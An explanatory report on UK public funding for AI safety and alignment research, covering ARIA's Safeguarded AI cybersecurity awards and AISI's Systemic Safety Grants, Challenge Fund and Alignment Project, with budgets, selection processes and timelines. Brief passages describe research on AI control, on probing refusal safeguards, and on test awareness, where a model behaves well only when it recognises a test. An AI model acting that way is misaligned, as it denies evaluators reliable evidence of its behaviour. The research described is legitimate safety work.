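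The blue teams work in eight-week sprints. Each team spends the first six weeks building a piece of software and proving that it meets a specification. The red team can watch this work, and in the seventh week it tries to break the result. In the eighth week the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees a new target with ARIA, normally a more ambitious one as AI improves. A proof should rule out every attack that the specification covers, so any successful attack is likely to reveal a mistake in the specification or in the blue team's assumptions.

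ARIA went beyond its original plan and chose eight projects, worth £22m in total. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The average of £2.75m per project is within the range for a blue team.

The awards look very different from the 22 theory awards that ARIA made in 2024.

| | Theory | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 22 | 8 |
| Budget | Up to £3.5m for the first year | £22m for up to 15 months |
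| Average | £159,000 for the year | £2.75m |
| Team | Nine and five members in two Oxford teams | Typically two to four people |
| Change of direction | Every month or quarter | Every eight weeks |
| Main output | A definition of modelling languages | Working software with published proofs |

A cybersecurity project receives about 14 times as much per year as the average theory project was due to get in its first year, but its team is no larger. Much of the difference is for computing. ARIA expects teams to budget up to £200,000 for it in an average sprint. With time for about seven sprints, that could come to £1.4m, half of an average award.

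University groups can apply alone or with partners, and many have the expertise in formal verification that ARIA needs. The timetable suits them less well, because ARIA planned to notify the first winners on 31 July for a start on 1 September, leaving a month to recruit anyone not already on staff. ARIA also looks for teams that have delivered substantial software before and rejects projects that do not aim to go beyond a research prototype, so academics whose best result would be a new theorem have little reason to apply.

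Groups that missed the first deadline could apply to another round, which closed on 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. In its procurement plans, ARIA expected a £10m rolling call shared between this programme and Scaling Trust, which is about secure dealings between AI agents.

The source of some of the money is unclear. ARIA still describes Safeguarded AI as a £59m programme, but the £22m is £13.6m more than the abandoned second phase was due to cost, and ARIA says the £18m from the machine-learning award went to tools. Including those sums, the amounts announced for the programme's calls total more than £67m. Either ARIA has spent less on some calls than it announced, or the programme has grown.

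### AI companies are doing it too

ARIA is betting that AI can reduce the work of formal verification enough to make it practical for ordinary software. An earlier project to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

Two results in autumn 2026 suggest that ARIA was right about the technology. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude models had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents verified the main cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal, down to the level of machine instructions. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri,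 2026) reports that the proof is more than three million lines long.

These results also support the decision to cancel the machine-learning award, at least for software. ARIA would have paid a new non-profit to develop proof-finding abilities that two large companies were about to demonstrate with their own models. Neither result shows whether commercial models can write a reliable model of a power grid, another of the award's aims.

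ARIA gave up on specialised models because companies would provide the capability anyway. The same reasoning raises a question about the £22m, since companies are now verifying important software too. Google, which develops Android, could presumably do some of the Android work itself. ARIA's projects may still add something, because each has an independent red team to test it and ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can check them. ARIA also wants lasting expertise in Britain. But to justify their cost, the projects will have to do more than show that AI can verify real software, which was no longer in much doubt by the time they had finished their first sprint.

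### Scaling Trust and the remaining money for theory

ARIA has already allocated Safeguarded AI's money for theory, but theorists could seek new funding from its Scaling Trust programme, which has nearly £50m. One of the programme's three tracks is for fundamental research. According to the grants website fundsforNGOs, the maximum is £3m for this track and £2m for the tooling track, and the first deadline is 24 March 2026. Research projects last 6 to 18 months, which is too short to support a whole PhD.

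The research track began with two teams, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The questions they are studying include whether confidentiality can be part of an AI model itself, without depending on separate safeguards, and how to train "self-proving" models, which give a checkable proof along with each answer. If asked whether 8,633 is prime, for example, such a model would answer no and add that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Proofs for most useful questions are much harder to produce and check.

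This research draws on cryptography and complexity theory, the study of how difficult problems are to solve, so a category theorist who won one of the 2024 awards would not necessarily be a strong candidate.

Universities did better in the tooling track, where they lead or jointly lead three of the first seven projects. At Cambridge, Martin Kleppmann is setting up a centre for cryptographic infrastructure with the SINE Foundation, and Amanda Prorok is studying how to hide identifying patterns (watermarks) in robots' movements. Tariq Elahi at Edinburgh is developing an AI agent that looks for security weaknesses in the rules agents use to communicate. The teams must make their work open-source by default, and ARIA will test tools and agents against one another in a competition called the Arena.

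### Good stewardship or a risk passed to academics?

ARIA stopped the machine-learning competition before it promised the £18m to anyone, so the direct cost was at most the £1m it had offered for planning. A conventional funder might well have completed the competition and made an award its own director no longer believed in. Dalrymple praised ARIA for letting directors change course "before the picture is complete", and AI companies' progress since then suggests waiting would have wasted money. ARIA also let the nine trials finish.

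The cancellation also hurt the applicants. Those without a planning grant had worked on long proposals at their own expense, and some may have persuaded donors to pledge millions of pounds or researchers to agree to join. ARIA had warned applicants that it might fund nobody, but it had linked that warning to the quality of the bids, so they could not have prepared for it losing interest in the question.

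Universities had more at stake in the trials than in that competition, whose award none of them could have held directly. In the trials, the loss probably fell hardest on junior staff. Foerster went on to lead BOLD, one of UKRI's two new AI laboratories, but a research associate on a fixed-term contract is much less likely to have another large grant within months, and may have joined partly because a second phase was planned.

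Some academics gained from the change. In May 2026 ARIA extended a University of Birmingham grant by 19 months and raised it from £0.6m to £1.5m. ARIA does not say which programme the grant belongs to, but Birmingham leads two projects in Safeguarded AI, and ARIA had moved £18m into the part of that programme that funds them.

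## The AI Security Institute's Systemic Safety Grants and Challenge Fund

AISI's first two grant schemes, the Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund, offered up to £200,000 per project, while ARIA's cybersecurity awards average £2.75m. AISI used the Systemic Safety Grants to look for problems that might deserve larger grants later. The Challenge Fund was for work on problems AISI had already identified. AISI announced 20 winners of Systemic Safety Grants in 2025 but does not appear to have published a list of Challenge Fund winners.

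### Exploratory grants for a new field

AISI originally planned to make about 20 exploratory grants and then invite bids for "more substantial proposals", according to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024). When the competition opened that autumn, the first phase had £4m of the £8.5m that ministers had announced in May, as Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported. The call for applications, reproduced in C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, offered £200,000 for 12 months, so 20 full-sized grants would use all £4m.

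Until then AISI had concentrated on testing models. The AI Safety Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* uses cyberattacks as an example to explain what the new grants would add. Testing a model's capabilities shows how much it could help an attacker, while a systemic safety project would examine how vulnerable infrastructure is to such attacks and how to protect it better, perhaps by using AI. AISI wanted work on risks that could arise within two to five years.

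*Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute's FAQ for applicants, lists among its aims funding groups that AISI had "little awareness of or so far underestimated". Universities, businesses, charities and public bodies could all apply, provided the project lead worked for an eligible UK organisation. Partners abroad could receive up to 30% of the money, or £60,000 of a full grant. Each person could lead only one application, but a university could submit any number.

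### How AISI chose the winners

The competition, which EPSRC and Innovate UK ran for AISI, had received more than 300 proposals when applications closed on 26 November 2024. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers reduced these to a shortlist of 82. Initial proposals included only a rough budget, and shortlisted applicants then had until 9 January to supply a detailed one and information about their partners.

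AISI had reserved the right to use a partial lottery in shortlisting. For example, reviewers might send the best 60 of 300 applications straight to the next stage, reject the weakest 150 and draw 22 more at random from the remaining 90. This can be fair because reviewers often disagree about middling proposals and a random draw does not favour applicants with famous names, but a slightly better proposal can lose to a slightly worse one. In its account of the competition, AISI credits the reviewers with the shortlist and does not mention a draw, so it may not have used one.

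An expert panel then assessed the 82 proposals for merit and potential impact. Its chair was Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group and a member of EPSRC's council. The panel made recommendations, but AISI made the final decision and could also consider how well each project served the programme's aims. AISI could therefore reject a proposal that the reviewers and the panel had both rated highly if it wanted a different mix of subjects.

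About 27% of applicants reached the panel, and 24% of those won funding. The overall success rate was less than 7%, about a third of UKRI's average of 21% for 2024-25.

### The university winners

Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects.

| Lead university | Project leaders | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi | Safety of AI agents that operate computers |
| Oxford, with McGill and Mila | Michael Bronstein, Reihaneh Rabbany and Shenyang Huang | AI agents for judging whether information is reliable |
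| Oxford | Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang | AI and hard choices |
| Edinburgh | Alexander Serb and Themis Prodromakis | AI guidance for investment strategies |
| Edinburgh | Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen | AI agents in competitive and co-operative games |
| King's College London, with two companies | Caitlin Bentley, Gordon Meadow and David Wavell | Skills for working safely with AI-controlled machines |
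| King's College London | Yali Du | Co-operation between generative AI agents |
| Cambridge, with Anglia Ruskin | Brian Sheil, Jennifer Schooling and Maya Indira Ganesh | AI in the public sector |
| Nottingham | Carl Macrae | Investigating AI safety incidents |
| East Anglia, with Sussex | Farhana Ferdousi Liza, Shoaib Ahmed and Katherine Deane | Resilience and accountability in AI |
| Queen Mary University of London | Gina Neff | Managing AI risks in the workplace |
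| Ulster | John Keers, Jun Liu and Niall McCarroll | AI agents in judges' decisions |
| Imperial College London | Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi | Running AI models on confidential data |
| Glasgow, with Edinburgh | Mark McGill, Richard Jones and Tanaya Guha | AI in wearable devices |
| Coventry | Qian Lu, Vasile Palade and Huw Davis | Synthetic data in driverless car development |
| Southampton, with UCL and Queensland University of Technology | Shoaib Ehsan, Jack Stilgoe and Michael Milford | AI that works out where a photograph was taken |
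| Leeds | Syed Zaidi, Zeinab Nizami and Maryam Hafeez | AI agents in telecoms networks |

The other three grants went to the Alan Turing Institute, the company Newton's Tree, and a partnership between Emlyn Square and the science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

Oxford, Edinburgh and King's together lead seven of the 17 university projects. The list also includes Coventry, Ulster and East Anglia, none of which leads a theory project in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. AISI therefore had some success in funding universities beyond the usual winners, partly because its call welcomed social science and law as well as computing.

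### Disinformation after a crisis

The Turing's project began with the riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024. Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell, of the institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), studied how people use AI to spread falsehoods after an attack or disaster. In the security magazine Intersec (2026), Stockwell explains that these moments are dangerous because, when reliable information is scarce, someone who wants to cause violence can fill the gap. AI chatbots can add to the problem because some people now ask them for news, and the chatbots have sometimes repeated false claims.

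In CETaS's *Meta Oversight Board Submission* (2025), sent to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, the team also reported that ordinary users and public officials on both sides had exploited generative AI during the Israel–Iran conflict of June 2025. The submission said that CETaS's report for AISI would appear early in 2026, and a report on the same subject came out in February 2026. That report found AI-enabled information threats in at least 15 major crises worldwide between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*.

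The researchers' main recommendation was a government crisis response strategy specifically for AI, with clear rules on what officials do when someone uses AI to mislead the public. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reports their view that existing procedures cannot cope with the speed and scale of the problem. They also wanted Ofcom, the communications regulator, to investigate AI's part in spreading false news after major incidents. Stockwell told The Independent that the same technology could help the public in a crisis (*Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*).

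The 15 crises show that the problem is widespread, but not how much harm AI caused. Rumours spread after attacks long before chatbots existed, and it is very hard to know what a crowd would have done without a particular fake image. The case for a response plan does not depend on knowing this, since a plan takes few resources to prepare, but restricting the tools themselves would need stronger evidence.

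### Choices with no best answer

At Oxford, the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang are working on a more abstract problem in how AI systems make decisions. Many systems score each option and choose the highest, which assumes that one option must be better than the other or the two must be exactly equal. Chang has long argued that there is another possibility, which she calls being "on a par".

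Suppose a hospital has to choose between a new scanner and three more nurses, and its managers cannot say that either is better. If the two were exactly equal in value, a £100 discount on the scanner should settle the matter. If the managers still find the choice just as hard, the options were not equal. A system that relied on scores would pick one anyway, possibly because of a meaningless difference of 0.01, while one that could recognise parity might pass the decision to a person.

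AISI described the project's aim as improving the theory behind AI decisions so that systems make safer and more aligned choices. It wrote that description at the start of the grant, so it includes no results. One practical test would be how often such a system refers decisions to people. If it referred every difficult decision, people might start approving its suggestions without thinking, and if it rarely referred any, the theory would make little difference.

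### The second phase

AISI told applicants it would use the results of the first phase to decide what to fund in the second. It does not appear to have opened the second phase by late 2026, and DSIT's January 2026 progress update reported no expansion of the scheme. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), published in August while the first projects were still under way, encouraged unsuccessful first-phase applicants to try the Alignment Project, the institute's larger fund for alignment research.

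The £8.5m that ministers announced therefore seems to have led to at most £4m in awards. The 17 university-led projects account for at most £3.4m of that, and part of their funding goes to partners outside British universities.

It is not clear what happened to the other £4.5m. AISI may have used it for the Challenge Fund, which had a similar budget and opened in March 2025, a month after the first systemic safety grants were due to start. However, the government called the Challenge Fund's money "fresh funding" and did not present it as a second phase. The fund also did not offer the larger grants that AISI had originally proposed. A team whose first project had gone well could only compete for another £200,000.

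### The Challenge Fund

The £5m Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, three weeks after AISI changed its name. It offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project to universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas. Besides alignment, they are:

- *Safeguards* stop people from misusing a model. A project might look for ways around a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack, then try to close them.
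- *Control* means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it has the wrong aims, for example by having people or other software check its actions.
- *Societal resilience* covers the effects of AI failures and misuse on services such as finance, healthcare and energy, much like the Systemic Safety Grants.

The list describes AISI's interests in more detail than the institute's new name did. The UK government's press release, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, opened with national security and economic growth, but in it AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, named alignment and human oversight as two of the field's main open questions. AISI also accepted proposals outside the four areas. It gave priority to research that had a clear practical use and would not happen without its money.

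Applicants first sent AISI a short expression of interest. If AISI liked it, one of its researchers, known as a research sponsor, helped them turn it into a full application. Academics therefore got expert advice before the final decision, and AISI could shape the research before paying for it. The sponsor might suggest a better experiment, or steer the project towards something more useful to AISI than to the applicant.

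Ministers said AISI would announce successful projects within 12 weeks. But the timetable in AISI's *Advancing AI safety and security through grant funding and collaborations* allowed 12 weeks for the first decision, typically four to six for developing the proposal, and another 12 for the final decision. Someone who applied on the opening day could have waited until the beginning of October for a final decision.

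AISI had also planned to pay most winners only after they had finished their projects and it had approved a final report. A university that hired a researcher for a year would have had to pay the whole salary before AISI paid it anything. Large universities can usually do that, but a small charity may not have the cash.

AISI changed the terms three months after the launch, when it had received more than 100 applications. *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced monthly payments in arrears, so winners would still spend first but recover the money much sooner. AISI also published guidance on which costs it would cover and revised the fund's research priorities to match its own research agenda more closely. The changes responded to applicants' complaints but came too late for anyone who had already decided the terms were unworkable.

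A notice from the AI Security Institute (2025) gives the fund's closing date as 1 August 2025, though the original date may have been much later. Intelapp's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, a listing on a website that tracks public contracts, still showed a deadline about seven months away when the fund was five months old. If that was the original date, AISI had planned to run the fund for about a year and closed it early. The most likely reason is the Alignment Project, which was by then taking applications for far larger grants in one of the same four areas.

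Without a list of winners, it is unclear how many British universities benefited, or whether AISI chose more security projects than alignment projects after its change of name. DSIT's spending records may identify individual payments. The £5m is the announced sum, and AISI may have awarded much less. The full amount would have paid for 25 projects at the maximum award or 100 at the minimum.

### Who could apply, and for what

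The two schemes had the same maximum grant but suited different applicants.

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Announced budget | £8.5m, with £4m for the first phase | £5m |
| Grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Who could lead | Universities, businesses, charities and public bodies in the UK | Universities and non-profits in any country |
| What AISI wanted | New ideas about risks to institutions and infrastructure | Answers to questions in its own research areas |
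| Who assessed proposals first | Outside reviewers | AISI |
| Applications | More than 300 | More than 100 in three months |

The Challenge Fund was better suited to British computer scientists working on control or alignment, but they had to compete with laboratories in other countries. Law lecturers studying AI in the courts had a better chance with the Systemic Safety Grants, as did anyone whose project needed a company as an equal partner. Newton's Tree could not have led a Challenge Fund project because the fund excluded businesses.

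### What £200,000 buys

Most of the cost of this research is staff time. In early 2026, for example, the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security* (2026) advertised a salary of £39,424 to £47,779 a year, and King's College London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate/Fellow Technical AI Safety* (2026) advertised £45,031 to £63,350, including a London allowance. The table adds an assumed 28% to salaries for the employer's pension contributions and National Insurance.

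| Post | Salary | Cost to the university | Years of work for £200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, lowest salary | £39,424 | £50,500 | 4.0 |
| Oxford, highest salary | £47,779 | £61,200 | 3.3 |
| King's, lowest salary | £45,031 | £57,600 | 3.5 |
| King's, highest salary | £63,350 | £81,100 | 2.5 |

A project could not spend all its funding on postdocs. Hiring two at £58,000 each would leave £84,000 for the lead academic's time, computing, travel and overheads. If a foreign partner took the full 30%, only £24,000 of that would remain, and the team would probably have to manage with one postdoc. The Challenge Fund's minimum of £50,000 would not quite pay for the cheapest postdoc for a year.

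Recruitment also takes up part of a 12-month project, because the department has to advertise the post, hold interviews and wait for the successful candidate to leave another job. If that takes four months, the main researcher has only eight months to work on the project. Applicants to the Alignment Project told AISI in August 2025 that starting within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to recruit anyone.

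Short grants are therefore easiest to use for those who already have a suitable researcher whose contract is about to end. This favours large, established groups, although the scheme set out to find overlooked ones. One-year posts are also hard to fill with good candidates. The Oxford post, which the American funder Open Philanthropy paid for, ran until the end of 2027, nearly two years after it was advertised.

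### For and against small, fast grants

Small grants make most sense when nobody knows which ideas will work. In 2024, systemic AI safety had few established researchers and no agreed list of problems. AISI split £4m among 20 subjects, from judges to telecoms networks, so a failure in any one would cost no more than £200,000. If it had backed four teams at £1m each, it would have had to guess which four subjects mattered most.

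Short grants are useful in a field where the technology changes every few months. Oxford's project on agents that operate computers could be out of date if it took three years. The Turing's disinformation study also suited a short grant because the team was already in place and could study crises as they happened.

Other subjects need longer. For example, AISI chose to fund research on how automation affects operators' skills. A researcher can interview ship operators and test them on a simulator within a year, but their skills may take five years to fade, so a 12-month project could easily miss the harm.

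Applications also take up a larger share of the total effort when grants are small. If each of the 300 systemic safety proposals took five days to write, applicants spent about seven working years on them. The 20 grants might pay for 40 years of postdocs' time, so applicants spent roughly one year for every six funded, not counting the time of the 150 reviewers. Short first-stage forms help, and a partial lottery could save reviewers some time, but neither does much for the 280 unfunded teams.

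The grants' value for money depends mostly on what follows them. AISI said that a main test of the first phase would be whether it identified promising directions for larger grants in the second. Without a larger grant, a successful pilot can still lead to a paper, a tool or a change in policy, and the team can apply elsewhere. But new funders will want their own evidence and run their own competitions, and the postdoc who did the work may have left before one of them awards a grant.

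## The Alignment Project

AISI's third grant scheme, the Alignment Project, pays up to £1m per project, five times the maximum in its first two schemes. It deals more directly with alignment and control than any other public scheme open to British universities. The fund had £15m when AISI launched it in July 2025. By February 2026 it had £27m and 60 projects. The largest known part of the increase came from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models AISI tests.

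### From £15m to £27m

Governments, companies and philanthropists backed the fund from the start, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Besides grants, the fund offered up to £5m of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services and a venture capital strand, in which private investors could buy shares in companies working on alignment. The credits were probably separate from the £15m, because CIFAR, a Canadian research charity and one of the partners, described them as an addition to it.

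Even the original £15m was large for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put it at $20m, and estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12m on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

After his team had read the applications, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, appealed on social media for more donors, writing that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was still £13m to £17m short. On 19 February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced another £12m, including £5.6m from OpenAI, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

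| Source of money | Funders at launch | Joined by February 2026 | Sums announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK public bodies | AISI, UKRI, ARIA | | Not given |
| Foreign public bodies | Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Australia's AI Safety Institute | Canada: up to C$1m (about £0.5m) |
| Companies | AWS, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft | OpenAI: £5.6m; AWS: up to £5m in computing credits |
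| Philanthropic funders and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | Not given |

About £21m of the £27m came from funders other than OpenAI and Canada. British taxpayers supplied at most that amount, and almost certainly less, since Microsoft, Australia and the philanthropic funders must have contributed something.

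The roles of UKRI and ARIA are unclear. AISI lists both as funders, but in their launch statements they described shared aims and did not mention payments. Charlotte Deane of EPSRC wrote of connecting fundamental science with the practical problems of alignment. Nora Ammann, then a technical specialist at ARIA, hoped for joint work on mathematically rigorous assurance that would complement Safeguarded AI. If either agency did pay, that money will also appear in its own totals.

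In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27m as "available" for research. AISI now says it awarded more than £27m to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. But Irving's appeal implied that about 100 good projects would cost £28m to £32m, or around £300,000 each. The average may be higher because applicants asked for more in their full proposals, or because the £27m includes some support in kind. AISI has not said how much of the money the winners have spent.

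### Choosing 60 projects from 800 applications

Applicants began with a short form, which allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and 200 on the budget. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a deadline of 10 September 2025 and a decision date of 17 September. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so it would have had to assess over 100 a day to meet that date.

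AISI's research sponsors reviewed these forms. To pass, a proposal had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to lead to something usable, and its team had to be able to deliver it. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals, about one in eight, and gave the rest no individual feedback.

Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to write a full application with a sponsor's help, as in the Challenge Fund. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the finished proposals, because AISI worried that they would champion work they had helped design. A selection board made the final decisions.

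This is a sensible precaution, but it came after sponsors' reviews had helped to eliminate about 87% of applicants. The independent panel and the board turned down only 41 of the remaining 101. An unusual idea that AISI's own researchers disliked would probably never have reached anyone else.

The overall success rate was about 7%, much the same as for the Systemic Safety Grants. But 59% of shortlisted teams won funding, compared with 24% in the earlier scheme, so fewer people wrote full proposals that were rejected.

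AISI had planned to notify applicants by 19 November but did not announce the winners until three months later. The search for more money may partly explain the delay. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company's grant let the fund support more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved.

### From complexity theory to cognitive science

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to attract people who had never worked on AI safety, so its *Our priority research areas* divides the subject into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The disciplines include computational complexity theory, cryptography, economics, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that the institute's researchers deliberately chose areas they thought the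 AI safety community underrated.

Complexity theory is a good example, because its researchers have long studied how a weak checker can get reliable answers from a powerful source it does not trust. People may soon have to do this when they supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. One proposal, known as debate, has two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. If one system claims that a 10,000-line program is safe, the judge can't check all of it, but can check the single line that the other system picks out as dangerous.

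A theorist would try to prove that honesty is the winning strategy in such a debate. A cognitive scientist might test whether a confident liar can still fool real judges. An economist might study what each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

The most ambitious version of this research aims for a guarantee that training will make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough data and computing time. Irving and colleagues (2026) point out in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. They hope to prove results under certain assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. Like the proofs in Safeguarded AI, the results would be only as reliable as the assumptions.

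### What the winners are studying

AISI's announcement describes three projects, all led from North America. One is from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its "Scientist AI" has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible. The system also tracks the sources of its information to help separate facts from opinions.

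In another of the three, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems. Part of their work is on memory. A developer can choose what an AI system remembers, which an employer can't do with staff, and this may offer a new way to control the system's behaviour.

**Rare failures** are the subject of Bei Jiang's project at the University of Alberta, one of four Canadian projects described by Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. The difficulty is easy to calculate. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* random tests is

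(1 − 1/1,000,000)^n.

After 100,000 tests, there is still a 90% chance that the evaluators have seen no failures. They would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Jiang plans to use statistical tools designed for rare events, which researchers seldom apply to language models. A common approach is to test the riskiest cases much more often than they occur, then correct for this. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a certain kind of trick question, and the model fails on one in 100 of those. Evaluators can estimate that failure rate with a few thousand trick questions, then multiply it by one in 10,000 to get one failure per million conversations. But they have to know which questions are risky, so the estimate will leave out any failure that nobody thought to look for.

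**Test awareness** threatens the same kind of evidence in a different way. If a model can recognise a test, it may behave well only during the test. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping are studying this ability at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany. Their work could be useful in AISI's testing.

All these descriptions date from the start of the grants, so they set out plans and contain no results.

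### How much went to British universities?

Neither AISI's announcement nor the government's gives the number of British projects or their total funding. The government says only that the 60 projects come from eight countries. AISI has published a full list of winners, which should at least make it possible to count the British projects.

The foreign awards put a loose upper limit on the number of British projects. Besides LawZero, the Yale project, Tübingen and the four Canadian projects, at least two are at Stanford. One, the third project in AISI's announcement, aims to make the results of AI training more predictable. Benjamin Van Roy leads another, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. That makes nine projects in three countries. If Britain is a fourth, the other four countries must have at least one project each, which leaves at most 47 for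 Britain. The true number could be far smaller.

Eight average-sized grants would be enough to make the Alignment Project British universities' most valuable AISI scheme. They would total £3.6m, more than the 17 university-led Systemic Safety projects could have received in total.

British applicants also had no protected share of the fund. Canada reserved its contribution for Canadian research, but AISI accepted applications from any country and did not say it would favour British ones. The Tübingen team says its money comes from DSIT, so the British government is paying for research in Germany. That makes sense if the aim is to solve alignment, since a good result will be useful wherever it comes from, but it is less helpful if ministers also want the fund to build expertise in British departments.

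### Four months or two years?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) advised applicants that projects it funded directly should last 4 to 6 months, compared with 6 to 24 months for the programme as a whole. It did not explain the difference. The most likely reason is the government's financial year, which ends on 31 March. A team that learned in mid-November that it had won funding and started two weeks later would have had four months left in that year, and departments cannot count on keeping money they have not spent. A company or foundation can more easily commit to two years of funding.

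Recruiting a postdoc could take all of a four-month project, and few good candidates would move for the two months left in a six-month one. Grants this short are therefore useful mainly for paying existing staff.

When applicants raised this problem, AISI replied that they could add recruitment time to their plans and that it would not reject a strong proposal for that reason alone. It would also consider start dates as late as March 2026. Grants could pay PhD students for work on the project but could not fund a whole four-year doctorate.

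At least one award was much longer than the advice suggested. According to the ELLIS Institute (2026), the Tübingen grant lasts two years and pays for five full-time researchers. At £60,000 a year each, roughly the cost of an experienced Oxford postdoc, they would cost £600,000 over the two years. AISI could therefore support a long project through its own department, DSIT, unless the money came from a partner and only passed through DSIT. The Canadian awards, worth C$165,000 each (about £90,000), last one year and may continue for a second.

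Five awards are too few to tell how long the other 55 last. But AISI had said the 4 to 6 months were not a strict limit, and the Tübingen team evidently asked for more. A British department that took the 4 to 6 months literally may have proposed a smaller project than AISI would have been willing to fund.

### The second round that did not open

In February 2026, AISI and the government said a second round would open that summer. But AISI later said in *The Alignment Project* that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

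It does not appear to have announced replacement funding for alignment researchers by late 2026. The closest is the £25m challenge fund in the Treasury's October package, but that is for AI and cyber security, so a theorist working on debate would have little chance of getting money from it.

AISI has not given a reason. Its leadership changed a good deal during the year, which may have contributed. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) wrote that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a non-profit in California while continuing to advise AISI. At least two other members of the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, joined him at the non-profit, Resolution. In July the government abolished DSIT, and by August AISI's interim director had also left, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported.

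The departures matter because the scheme uses a lot of expert time. AISI told applicants to expect monthly calls with their research sponsors, which means about 60 calls a month for 60 projects, on top of reviewing new applications. AISI still has an alignment team, and *Current openings at AI Security Institute* lists a vacancy in it. But a smaller or less experienced team would find it hard to supervise the first round while selecting a second.

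Money is another possible reason. AISI's planned budget is flat, and the first round needed a public appeal and £12m of extra funding to reach 60 projects.

The 41 shortlisted teams that did not win funding have lost the most. They had spent weeks improving their proposals with an AISI expert, and AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a later round. These teams now have no obvious place to send them. Resolution may eventually make grants, but its founders say they will concentrate on research within the organisation.

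### Money from AI companies

OpenAI's £5.6m is about a fifth of the fund. AISI depends on the company's goodwill for access to its models, so it has reason to avoid offending OpenAI. Researchers whose salaries come from OpenAI might also hesitate to publish evidence that one of the company's models hides its aims. *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), in the trade publication Capacity, also linked the new money to questions about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on.

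OpenAI says its grant does not influence how the fund selects projects. This is fairly convincing for the first round, because AISI had published its research priorities before OpenAI joined, and the company says its money went towards proposals that had already been reviewed. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the grant.

Other parts of the arrangement are less reassuring. AISI's guidance let each funder score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's promise does not bind Anthropic, AWS or Microsoft, and Anthropic and AWS were partners from the beginning, before anyone had applied. AISI also told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend partly on the funder, and it did not promise that researchers could publish findings that embarrassed a funder.

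The advisory board has potential conflicts too. Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Bengio advises the fund, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won one of its grants. The advisers guide the fund's research focus, while a separate panel and board choose the winners. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest throughout the assessment, but it has not explained how it handled LawZero's application.

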